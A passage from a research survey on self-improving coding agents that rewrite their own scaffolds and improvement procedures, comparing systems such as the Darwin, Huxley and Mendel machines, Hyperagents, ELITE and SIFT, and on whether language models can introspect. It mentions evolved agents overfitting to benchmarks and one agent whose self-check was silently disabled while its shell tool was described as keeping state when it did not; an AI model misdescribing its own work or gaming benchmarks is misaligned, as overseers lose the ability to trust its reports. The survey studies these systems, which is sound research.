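Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Its lineage has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 7, so its lineage has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. The Darwin machine would score A higher, while the Huxley machine would score B higher.

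This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even after Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the estimate has a smaller advantage on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin machine and 0.44 for SICA.

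The Huxley machine also evaluates agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 24 agents after 200 tests and 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with GPT-5 making the edits, GPT-5-mini attempting the tasks, and a limit of 800 task evaluations. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 40% to 56.7% for the Huxley machine and 53.3% for the Darwin machine. SICA reached 50.0%, but its run broke down after 360 evaluations because its prompts had become too long. The top two were only two tasks apart, but the difference in computing time was larger. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine used 1,231, though some of the saving came from running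 edits and tests in parallel.

All three systems started at 20.3% on Polyglot, where one Qwen3-Coder model made the edits and a smaller one attempted the tasks. The Huxley machine reached 30.5%, the Darwin machine 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. In a longer run of 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5-mini from 53.2% to 61.4%.

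Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how promising every lineage was could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The second assumption removes the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine. The practical system only estimates how promising each lineage is.

A record of how an agent's relatives performed predicts the agent's potential better than its own score does. This estimate is relevant to self-understanding because it does not involve reading any code.

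### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin machine can rewrite its coding agent but not the step that tells the agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and of earlier test results, and decides what to change. The underlying model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents remain fixed.

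On the 50 Polyglot training tasks, hyperagents improved from 14.0% to 34.0%, while the Darwin machine improved from 14.0% to 38.0% in the same set-up. Making more of the system editable therefore brought no advantage in coding.

The advantage appeared in tasks where coding skill is less directly useful. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents' median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robotics. With the meta agent fixed, the scores reached only 0.0 and 0.213. The original Darwin machine scored 0.0 on both tasks, but a version that the researchers adapted to them by hand reached 0.590 and 0.348. The difference between that version and the hyperagents was not statistically significant, so the hyperagents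 replaced some human engineering without clearly improving on it.

The starting score of 0.0 on paper review is also misleading. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would have been right about half the time. Much of the apparent gain could come from fixing the output format.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence about the improvement procedure itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and used them to develop an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and varied which part came from the earlier runs:

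| Part taken from earlier runs | Median gain in test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so these systems had learned something about making improvements that was useful in a new subject. The first task agent again scored zero because of its output format, which makes the gain look larger than the difference in grading skill.

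When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead let the meta agent keep changing for 200 rounds, systems that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The earlier experience seems to have sped up progress without noticeably raising the level the system could reach.

The successful meta agents had built themselves a tracker for comparing scores across versions and a memory for storing conclusions. In one entry, an agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and that version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining them. In another, an agent recorded that a later change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. These notes are a simple self-model, built from observed behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think such features explain the transfer, based on their reading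 of the code and logs, but they did not remove the memory to see whether the gain disappeared.

### Comparing failures before editing

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems usually diagnosed an agent from one failed attempt at one task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains why this can mislead. A single failure may come from a random slip, such as a mistyped search pattern, or from a lasting flaw in the scaffold. A system that can't tell them apart may add a permanent rule to prevent a slip that wouldn't have happened again.

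The Mendel machine sometimes diagnoses a single failure in the usual way. It can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one of the two succeeded, the other looks for a useful difference in the successful agent's approach and adapts it to its own code. The comparisons use logs the system has already collected, so they require no extra tests.

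Liu and colleagues describe the benefit with a simple model. Let s be the chance that an edit repairs a flaw once the agent has targeted it. If the agent picks one of the possible causes at random, the chance that the edit fixes a real flaw is

s × (real flaws among the possible causes) / (all possible causes)

For example, if a failure has ten possible causes and one is real, the chance that a candidate helps is s/10. If a second failure has the same real cause but shares only three of the ten possible causes, comparing the two raises the chance to s/3. Better diagnosis therefore raises p, the share of candidates that help. The model assumes that the comparison doesn't rule out the real cause. Liu and colleagues set the advantage of comparison by hand in their simulations, so only experiments with real agents can show whether a language model uses comparison well.

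In a comparison, the Mendel machine and the Huxley machine used the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), the same starting agents, and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with the Mendel machine and to 73.3% with the Huxley machine. On a 60-task Polyglot subset, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with the Mendel machine and to 77.9% with the Huxley machine. Running times were similar.

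This comparison is the clearest available test of better diagnosis against more search, because both systems made the same number of edits and ran the same number of tests. It doesn't fully isolate diagnosis, though, because the Mendel machine also chooses its tests differently, favouring tasks that earlier agents have failed. The gap on SWE-bench is also only three tasks.

The ablations on Polyglot are puzzling too. The system scored 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across lineages. The latter is below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, even though the Huxley machine uses neither kind of comparison. Random variation between runs could explain this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs. The result supports a benefit from comparison, but its size is uncertain.

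Shah and Kathrotia cite ablations of a system called Meta-Harness, in which an optimizer given only scores or short summaries stalled near its starting level. With access to full logs, earlier code and the differences between versions, it could find problems that recurred across dozens of runs.

They also describe how to tell a flaw in the scaffold from a limit of the model. If the model identifies the right fix but the editing tool rejects its patch, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool works and the model still gets the logic wrong on every attempt, the system should leave the scaffold alone. This avoids wasting resources on candidates that could not have helped.

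### Whether the gains transfer

If an agent has merely adapted to its test tasks, its gains should disappear on other tasks. Each row below compares the starting and evolved agents using the same model and tasks. Scores are not comparable across rows.

| System and original setting | New setting | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
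| Darwin, SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Darwin, Polyglot with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified | Unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| Mendel, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench with Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

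Most of the gains transfer at least partly, but the amount varies widely. The Darwin machine's Polyglot agent added only 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even on the same tasks. The Huxley machine's Polyglot agent did worse than its starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 16.7% to 13.3%.

The successful transfers are good evidence that the systems found useful improvements, but they count somewhat against the idea that an agent succeeded by understanding its own particular model. If it had, the gain should shrink with a different model. The Mendel machine's SWE-bench gain instead grew from 10 points with Qwen to 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek started lower and had more room to improve. More likely, the starting scaffolds had faults that would hinder any model, such as an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files.

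Some of the improvement also comes from using more computation per task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that their better agents cost more to run, as expected if an agent makes several attempts and picks one. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, cites a critical evaluation which found that evolved scaffolds can overfit badly and may do no better than the original agent given more computation. A fair comparison would give the original agent as much computation per task as the evolved one.

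### How much the agents understand about themselves

All of these systems edit readable code and prompts around a fixed model. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, while language models can work with natural language, which greatly reduces the number of changes worth considering. Lenat had a similar experience with AM and EURISKO, where small changes worked only in a suitable notation. Being able to read the code and prompts probably helps a great deal compared with changing program text blindly.

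But the agents use general programming knowledge for this, and need little knowledge specifically about themselves. In the Darwin machine, o1 diagnoses an agent that runs on Claude. In the Huxley machine's SWE-bench experiment, GPT-5 edits an agent that runs on GPT-5-mini. These systems need a model that can read the design competently, and it can be a different model from the one inside the agent.

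These agents also have a limited ability to predict the effects of their edits. Testing showed that nearly half of the Darwin machine's children could no longer edit code, even though the parent could read every line of its scaffold and had a written guide to the repository.

None of the ablations varied how readable the scaffold was. A direct experiment would run the same loop twice, once with a clear scaffold and once with an equivalent one whose names are meaningless and functions are merged, and compare the compute used per accepted improvement. Shah and Kathrotia come closest to testing modularity. They found on SWE-bench Lite that editing one part of the scaffold at a time, with checks before accepting each change, beat rewriting the whole scaffold and used far fewer tokens. Since the checks were part of the method, the result doesn't isolate the effect of modularity.

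### Fixed and growing sets of changes

A system can keep improving only while better versions remain within reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that returns diminish while the set of reachable changes stays fixed, so steady gains would require the set to keep growing. Growth alone does not guarantee steady gains, because each new change could add less than the last.

They assume without proof that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set, but only up to a limit imposed by the weights. If so, freezing the weights puts a ceiling on progress, but progress need not slow steadily as it approaches that ceiling.

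The Darwin machine's results fit this account. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made every edit, but continued for longer when improved agents made the edits. Better editing tools may have made new changes possible, or they may only have made the agent more likely to succeed at changes that were already possible.

These explanations are hard to separate because "reachable" is ambiguous. The agents write ordinary Python, so in principle they could produce any scaffold in the first round. In practice, a change is reachable only if the agent has a reasonable chance of finding it within its budget. In that sense, enlarging the set of reachable changes means making previously very unlikely changes more likely, and the distinction between speed and ceiling becomes a matter of degree.

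Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they cannot measure the reachable set directly. They propose, but did not run, an experiment that keeps a model fixed and adds capabilities to its scaffold one at a time. The experiment would measure the gain from each round of revision and the number of tasks the agent can solve at all within many attempts. The second measure would show whether a new tool had let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

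Adding agents does not necessarily enlarge the set, because agents that share a model often share its weaknesses. In Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' tests, 30 agents from one model family attempted 55 tasks, and most of the agents failed on 23 of them. There was at least one task that none of the 30 solved. An archive with hundreds of scaffolds could have the same problem if they all use the same model.

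Zhou provides some evidence that the model limits how far self-improvement can go. In Zhou's system, a single frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, plays text-based games, rewrites its scaffold and revises its strategy for rewriting it. Progress scores rose in four moderately difficult games, with gains ranging from 15.0 points (MiniHack) to 39.3 points (BabyAI), but did not improve meaningfully in NetHack, which is much harder. The model may have been too weak for NetHack, but the game also gave it too little feedback to tell good changes from bad ones. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

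Zhou also turned the model's reasoning mode off during play and on during rewriting. This keeps the model's ability during play constant, but some of the gain may come from reasoning the model did in advance and stored in the scaffold. A model that could reason during play might gain less from the same changes.

Stronger models may be able to use more freedom. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that better evidence helps only if the model can use it to work out why an agent failed.

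Benchmark scores are a poor measure of whether the set is still growing, because the scores themselves can't exceed 100%. The Mendel machine's best agent scored 93.2% on its Polyglot subset, which left only about four tasks to solve. Its score would soon have levelled off even if the agent had kept getting better at improving itself.

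## Agents that judge their own edits by reading them

The Darwin Gödel Machine spends most of its budget running new agents on benchmark tasks. An agent that could tell which changes to keep just by reading the code would save most of that money. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called ELITE and is the most direct test so far of whether an agent can do this.

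### How ELITE works

ELITE edits an agent's scaffold and leaves the model's weights alone. The same model writes the edits and later solves the tasks. Each of its ten rounds goes as follows:

1. The model reads the scaffold's source code and a short record of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a weakness in the code, a mechanism that would fix it, and the conditions that a finished version must meet.
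2. The system implements each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Scripts check that each child compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. The model reads a summary of every child that passed and reads the full code of a few. It looks for mechanisms that complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes the compatible ones afresh into the parent.
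5. Scripts run the merged agent through a few staged exchanges, to check that every tool call gets an answer in the right order and that the agent stops. If it fails, the parent stays in place for the next round.

The loop uses no benchmark results. In one round, a child agent made the shell tool report whether a command had failed, but the tool still timed out on very long output. Another child could return all of a 100,000-line output but did not report failures. The merged agent could report failures and return the full output.

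Merging can also repair a child's mistakes. One child let the agent replace text that only roughly matched its request. If the agent asked to replace "timeout_s", which did not exist, the child would change "timeout_ms" instead. The merged version allowed differences only in trailing spaces.

### Results

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The success figures are averages over three runs of each system.

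| | Starting agent | ELITE | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Task evaluations in the loop | | 0 | 810 | 800 |
| Tokens, in millions | | 80 | 2,900 | 2,100 |
| Cost | | $8 | $45 | $30 |
| Hours | | 4.9 | 43.2 | 15.7 |

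ELITE evolved 8.8 times faster than the Darwin machine and 3.2 times faster than the Huxley machine, and it scored within three points of both on SWE-bench Pro. That comparison favours the other two systems, because they had used results from the same 60 tasks to guide their search. ELITE scored higher than both on the other two benchmarks, which no system had used this way.

The time ratios depend on the set-up. The Huxley machine could run 20 jobs at once, while the Darwin machine edited one agent at a time. Both ran for about 800 evaluations, so the ratios compare whole runs, not the time each system took to reach a given score. ELITE's advantage in cost is smaller, at 5.6 and 3.8 times.

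With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%. The Darwin machine reached 50.0% and the Huxley machine 48.3%, each in a single run. ELITE again had the best scores on the other two benchmarks.

The starting agent was also easy to improve. Its editing tool could only replace whole files, and its shell kept no state between commands. In one run that Ren and colleagues later tested in detail, six of the first seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. Almost any sensible fix therefore brought a large gain. The merged agent scored 81.7%, so the first accepted change brought over four fifths of the run's total gain. Four more accepted changes added only 5 points overall, and two of them lowered the score.

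ELITE also improved a better starting agent, which combined mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with the much stronger model Claude Opus 5.5. The Pro score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted changes. This was a single run, and the gain amounts to seven tasks.

### What the ablations show about reading

Ren and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of ELITE. Except where the table says otherwise, each row comes from one run.

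| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE (three runs) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Picks one child by reading | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Picks one child by running 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Implements all seven proposals together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| No structured list of limitations | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| No mechanical checks (three runs) | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

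The cleanest comparison of reading with running is between the two versions that pick one child. Both make seven children per round, but one chooses by reading their code and the other by testing them, which takes 210 task runs. The testing version solved five more tasks than the reading version on Pro, the benchmark it used for choosing, one more on Verified, and one fewer on Polyglot. Testing therefore seems to find agents that do better on the benchmark used to choose them, but this small sample gives little sign that they are better in general.

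The last row shows that reading alone doesn't explain ELITE's gains. Without the mechanical checks, ten rounds of careful reading left the agent no better than at the start on Pro and much worse on the other benchmarks. The checks take little compute and don't measure how well an agent solves tasks, but they do involve running the program. ELITE therefore replaced benchmark tests with a combination of reading and a brief trial run.

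Most of this protection probably comes from the final check. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, seven children failed the earlier check, but six of those failures were false alarms. The final check stopped two merged agents with real faults. One would otherwise have become the parent for the next round, and the other would have been the run's final agent.

### Ranking agents by their code

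ELITE never tests its candidates on tasks. A more cautious use of reading is to decide which candidates to test first. SIFT, the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, has a language model compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten of the best existing agents. The judge never sees the tasks or any results. SIFT turns its verdicts into a strength θ for each agent, chosen so that the chance of the judge preferring agent i to agent j is about

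θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent with a strength of 3 should win three quarters of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. SIFT uses the resulting ranking, along with test scores, to choose which agents to edit next and which to test first.

The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with later test results, and more closely when the judge read complete files. Across 50 agents from one Polyglot run, the rank correlation with measured accuracy was 0.40 when the judge saw the original program and the chain of changes, and 0.68 when it saw each agent's complete files (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Both versions contain the same information in principle, but with the first the judge had to work out the final program from a series of patches. This is some of the best evidence in this field that the form of a description matters as well as its content.

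Reading can also reveal faults that a short test misses. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command line, the agent with the highest score on 50 search tasks solved an average of 25.0 of the full 89 tasks. The agent the judge preferred had a slightly lower search score but solved an average of 32.7. The judge had noticed that the top-scoring agent's main new feature, a check on its own answers, was switched off by default. It also found that the agent's rewritten shell tool was described as keeping its state between commands but started afresh each time.

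In that experiment, a search without the judge produced an agent that solved 26.0 tasks, the same as the starting agent, but there was only one search of each kind. On Polyglot with o3-mini, the final score was 29.8% without a judge, 31.6% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 35.1% with the stronger GPT-5.4. In the strongest runs, the judge was a better model than the one inside the agents, so those runs are better evidence of what a competent reader can see in an agent's code than of whether an agent can judge itself.

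### A score that involves no understanding

Better-than-chance prediction does not by itself show that a system understands an edit. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, predicted the value of edits with a simple formula:

score = w₀ × (parent's success rate) + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈ + b

The numbers e₁ to e₈ come from the diff, the list of lines that an edit adds and removes. A standard program turns the diff into 1,536 numbers that reflect its wording and subject, and a random projection compresses these to eight. To set the weights w and the constant b, each run first measures 96 edits on 16 tasks, four times each, and their parents' success rates on a separate set of tasks. It then makes eight proposals at each of 24 steps and tests only the one with the highest score.

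The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with measured success. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the method's final agents solved 87.0% of unseen tasks. That was 2.8 points more than the 84.2% from a version that used only the parent's success rate (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0). It was also 1.9 points more than the 85.1% from a selection rule modelled on the Huxley machine's, but this lead could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 4.7). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method and the Huxley-style rule were nearly equal, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

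The method did not use fewer evaluations either. Darzi and colleagues gave every system the same number, and on HumanEval+ the method used 86% of its evaluations to set the weights.

This score is a prediction in the sense that matters for speed, but it uses almost no information about how the agent works. Changing "fewer than three attempts" to "more than three attempts" barely alters the text of a diff, so the score would barely change, even though the program would do the opposite. The formula also uses only the parent's success rate, not its code, so it gives the same edit the same score for two parents with equal success rates, even if one of them already contains the fix.

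A language model can take such things into account, although it is also a statistical system. The SIFT judge's objection to the switched-off feature depended on how one part of the program controlled another, and anyone could check it against the code. A reasonable working test of understanding is whether a judge's prediction changes when the program's behaviour changes and stays the same when only its wording does. Nobody has run this test on the judges in these systems.

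### Foreseeing fixes and foreseeing damage

Some systems make the agent write down its predictions, which allows a more detailed check. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had an agent name the tasks that each round of edits would fix and the tasks that it might break. The agent, which used GPT-5.4, had access to the scaffold's files and to analyses of earlier attempts. Over nine rounds on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, its predictions compared with random guesses as follows:

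| | Agent | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fixes that happened | 33.7% | 6.5% |
| Actual fixes that it had predicted | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Predicted failures that happened | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Actual new failures that it had predicted | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent was about five times better than chance at predicting which tasks its edits would fix, but only about twice as good as chance at predicting which tasks they would break. It missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that its edits broke. The agent probably predicts fixes better because an edit starts from a known problem, so it has already studied the tasks it hopes to fix, while damage can appear anywhere. ELITE's collapse without mechanical checks fits this pattern.

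An agent can also be right about an edit overall and wrong about the details. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), the score on one group of tasks rose from 10.0 to 62.5 after an edit, but only one of the five individual fixes the agent had predicted happened.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of how much reading an edit helps to predict its effect. It adds a forecaster to the Hyperagents system. The forecaster reads a proposed edit and estimates how the new agent will do on each task. If it predicts poor results, the agent gets one chance to revise the edit before testing. For 15 edits, the paper compares these forecasts with those the same model made when given the parent's code and all past results, but not the edit or the modified code. Including the edit reduced the prediction error by 16%. Most of the forecaster's accuracy therefore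 came from the record of earlier agents, though 15 edits are too few for a precise estimate.

On Polyglot, new agents solved a median of 17.0% of ten preliminary tasks in the original system, 29.3% when the agent reread every edit once, and 36.5% when it also had the forecast. It is uncertain whether forecasts also made improvement faster than rereading alone. Xie and colleagues measured speed by averaging the best score so far over the whole run. On this measure, scaled from 0 to 100, their main system beat plain rereading by 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3.

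An agent that doesn't forecast or test the effects of its edits may also propose rather generic improvements to itself. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Claude Code review its finished work on 30 tasks and propose changes to its scaffold. Most of the 125 proposals referred to something that had happened during the tasks, but 18 of the 43 about automated code-style checks recommended a practice regardless of what had happened.

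### How much reading saves

In the formula (c + e) / p, a judge that reads candidates adds a little to the cost of each one and reduces the number that need a full evaluation. SIFT's prices give realistic values. Proposing and implementing a candidate costs about $0.12, ten comparisons by the judge cost $0.44, and a 50-task evaluation costs $6.00. Suppose that one candidate in ten helps and that the system tests only the candidates the judge approves. (SIFT itself uses the judge to set priorities and does not reject candidates this way.)

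| Judge | Average cost per candidate | Cost of one improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.12 | $61 |
| Rejects half, at random | $3.56 | $71 |
| Rejects half, keeps 80% of the helpful ones | $3.56 | $45 |
| Rejects 80%, keeps 80% of the helpful ones | $1.76 | $22 |

A useless judge makes improvement more expensive, because reading the candidates costs money and half of the good ones are rejected. A good judge cuts the cost by almost two thirds. Dropping the evaluation, as ELITE does, would lower the cost with a good judge to $7. But 12 of every 20 changes that this judge approved would not help, and some of those would do harm that nobody measured.

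ELITE could do this because its early success rate was so high. When six of seven candidates help, an agent mainly needs to avoid the disastrous one and has little need to choose among the rest. The saving should shrink as the obvious faults disappear and the effects of a change become harder to see in the code.

Reading also takes resources. On Polyglot, the average best score of Xie and colleagues' system over 40 rounds was 46% higher than the original system's, but their system used more than three times as many tokens. Part of the increase in token use came from testing, since more of the new agents passed the preliminary tasks and went on to the full set. When both systems used the same number of tokens, the advantage fell to 11%.

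### The missing comparison

These experiments change how much text the reader gets or replace reading with something else, but none makes the same code harder to read. ELITE would suit an experiment that did, because every choice it makes depends on reading the source. At about $8 a run, ten runs with the normal scaffold and ten with a scrambled equivalent would cost about $160, not counting tests of the final agents. If the agents with scrambled code improved just as much, legibility would matter less than ELITE's design suggests.

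Even a large difference would apply only to scaffolds. ELITE's improvements, like those of the earlier agents, were not specific to one model's weights. Ren and colleagues took the scaffold that DeepSeek had evolved and ran it with Qwen, where it outperformed the scaffolds transferred from the Darwin and Huxley machines on all three benchmarks.

ELITE has no equivalent for weights. The mechanical checks would carry over, since a script can check that an edited weights file loads and produces text. But the difference between two versions of a network is a list of billions of small numerical changes, and no current model can read two such lists, work out which mechanism each one adds, and write a third that combines them.

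## What language models know about their own weights, and what they can change

The largest current models have around a trillion weights, while a large context window, the text a model can take in at once, holds about a million tokens. Even if each weight took up only one token, a model would have to fill its window a million times to read its own weights. A network performs about 2 operations per weight for every token it reads and about 6 for every token it trains on, so reading all its weights once would take as much computation as training on about 330 billion tokens.

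A model with access to its weights file could write a program to search it, but individual weights, unlike the columns of a database, have no labels. The program could find the largest of a trillion weights fairly quickly, but the result would be useless to anyone who doesn't know what that weight does.

### Improving weights without reading them

Training improves the weights anyway. It requires a number that measures the network's errors, called the loss, and the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

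new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the correct answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18, the prediction rises to 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05, all without using any information about what w is for.

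Finding the slope of the error for each of a trillion weights by changing them one at a time would take a trillion runs of the network. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers and finds all the slopes with about as much computation as three runs. The list of slopes, called the gradient, speeds up improvement because it predicts which small changes will help before anyone tries them. This is why networks have improved so quickly even though hardly anyone can interpret their weights.

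But the gradient shows only how small changes to existing weights would affect the loss on the training examples. It doesn't show whether the network should have a different kind of memory, or what data to train it on next. A self-model would be most useful for decisions like these.

### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider with the same data could not learn. They asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if someone asked them to continue a list of countries.

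They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had seen in this training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

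GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

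Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model may work out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", and then pick out its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama predicted its own behavior on this task with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

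If this explanation is right, the ability is of little use for redesign. A network that simulates itself is running its current weights, so it can predict a change's effects only after someone has made the change, and a designer needs to know them beforehand. Binder and colleagues see no practical application for the tasks they tested, since anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it.

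*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that the advantage may also come from differences between the models and not from self-knowledge. Its experiment included nearly identical models, such as copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. The researchers measured which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, which directly reflects its knowledge of grammar, and then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

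Song and colleagues found no such effect in 21 open models. Models predicted similar models well, and they predicted themselves no better than that similarity would explain. A model's answers agreed only weakly with its probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues tested models without special training. Before Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, those models also did little better than guessing the most common answer. Models may therefore have some self-knowledge that they don't normally use. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that training a model to explain itself takes significantly less data than training it to explain another model.

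### Whether models can detect changes inside themselves

Other experiments concern activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, activations change with every word.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before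 writing anything about the concept, so it wasn't inferring the answer from its own words.

The model may still have detected only that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well, so predicting the labels did not require access to the activations.

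Even locating an injection may be fairly easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations in one of nine sentences and asked which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the answer in the activations at the end of the prompt. With strong injections in the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, the results at different stages of training were:

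| Stage of training | Simple classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

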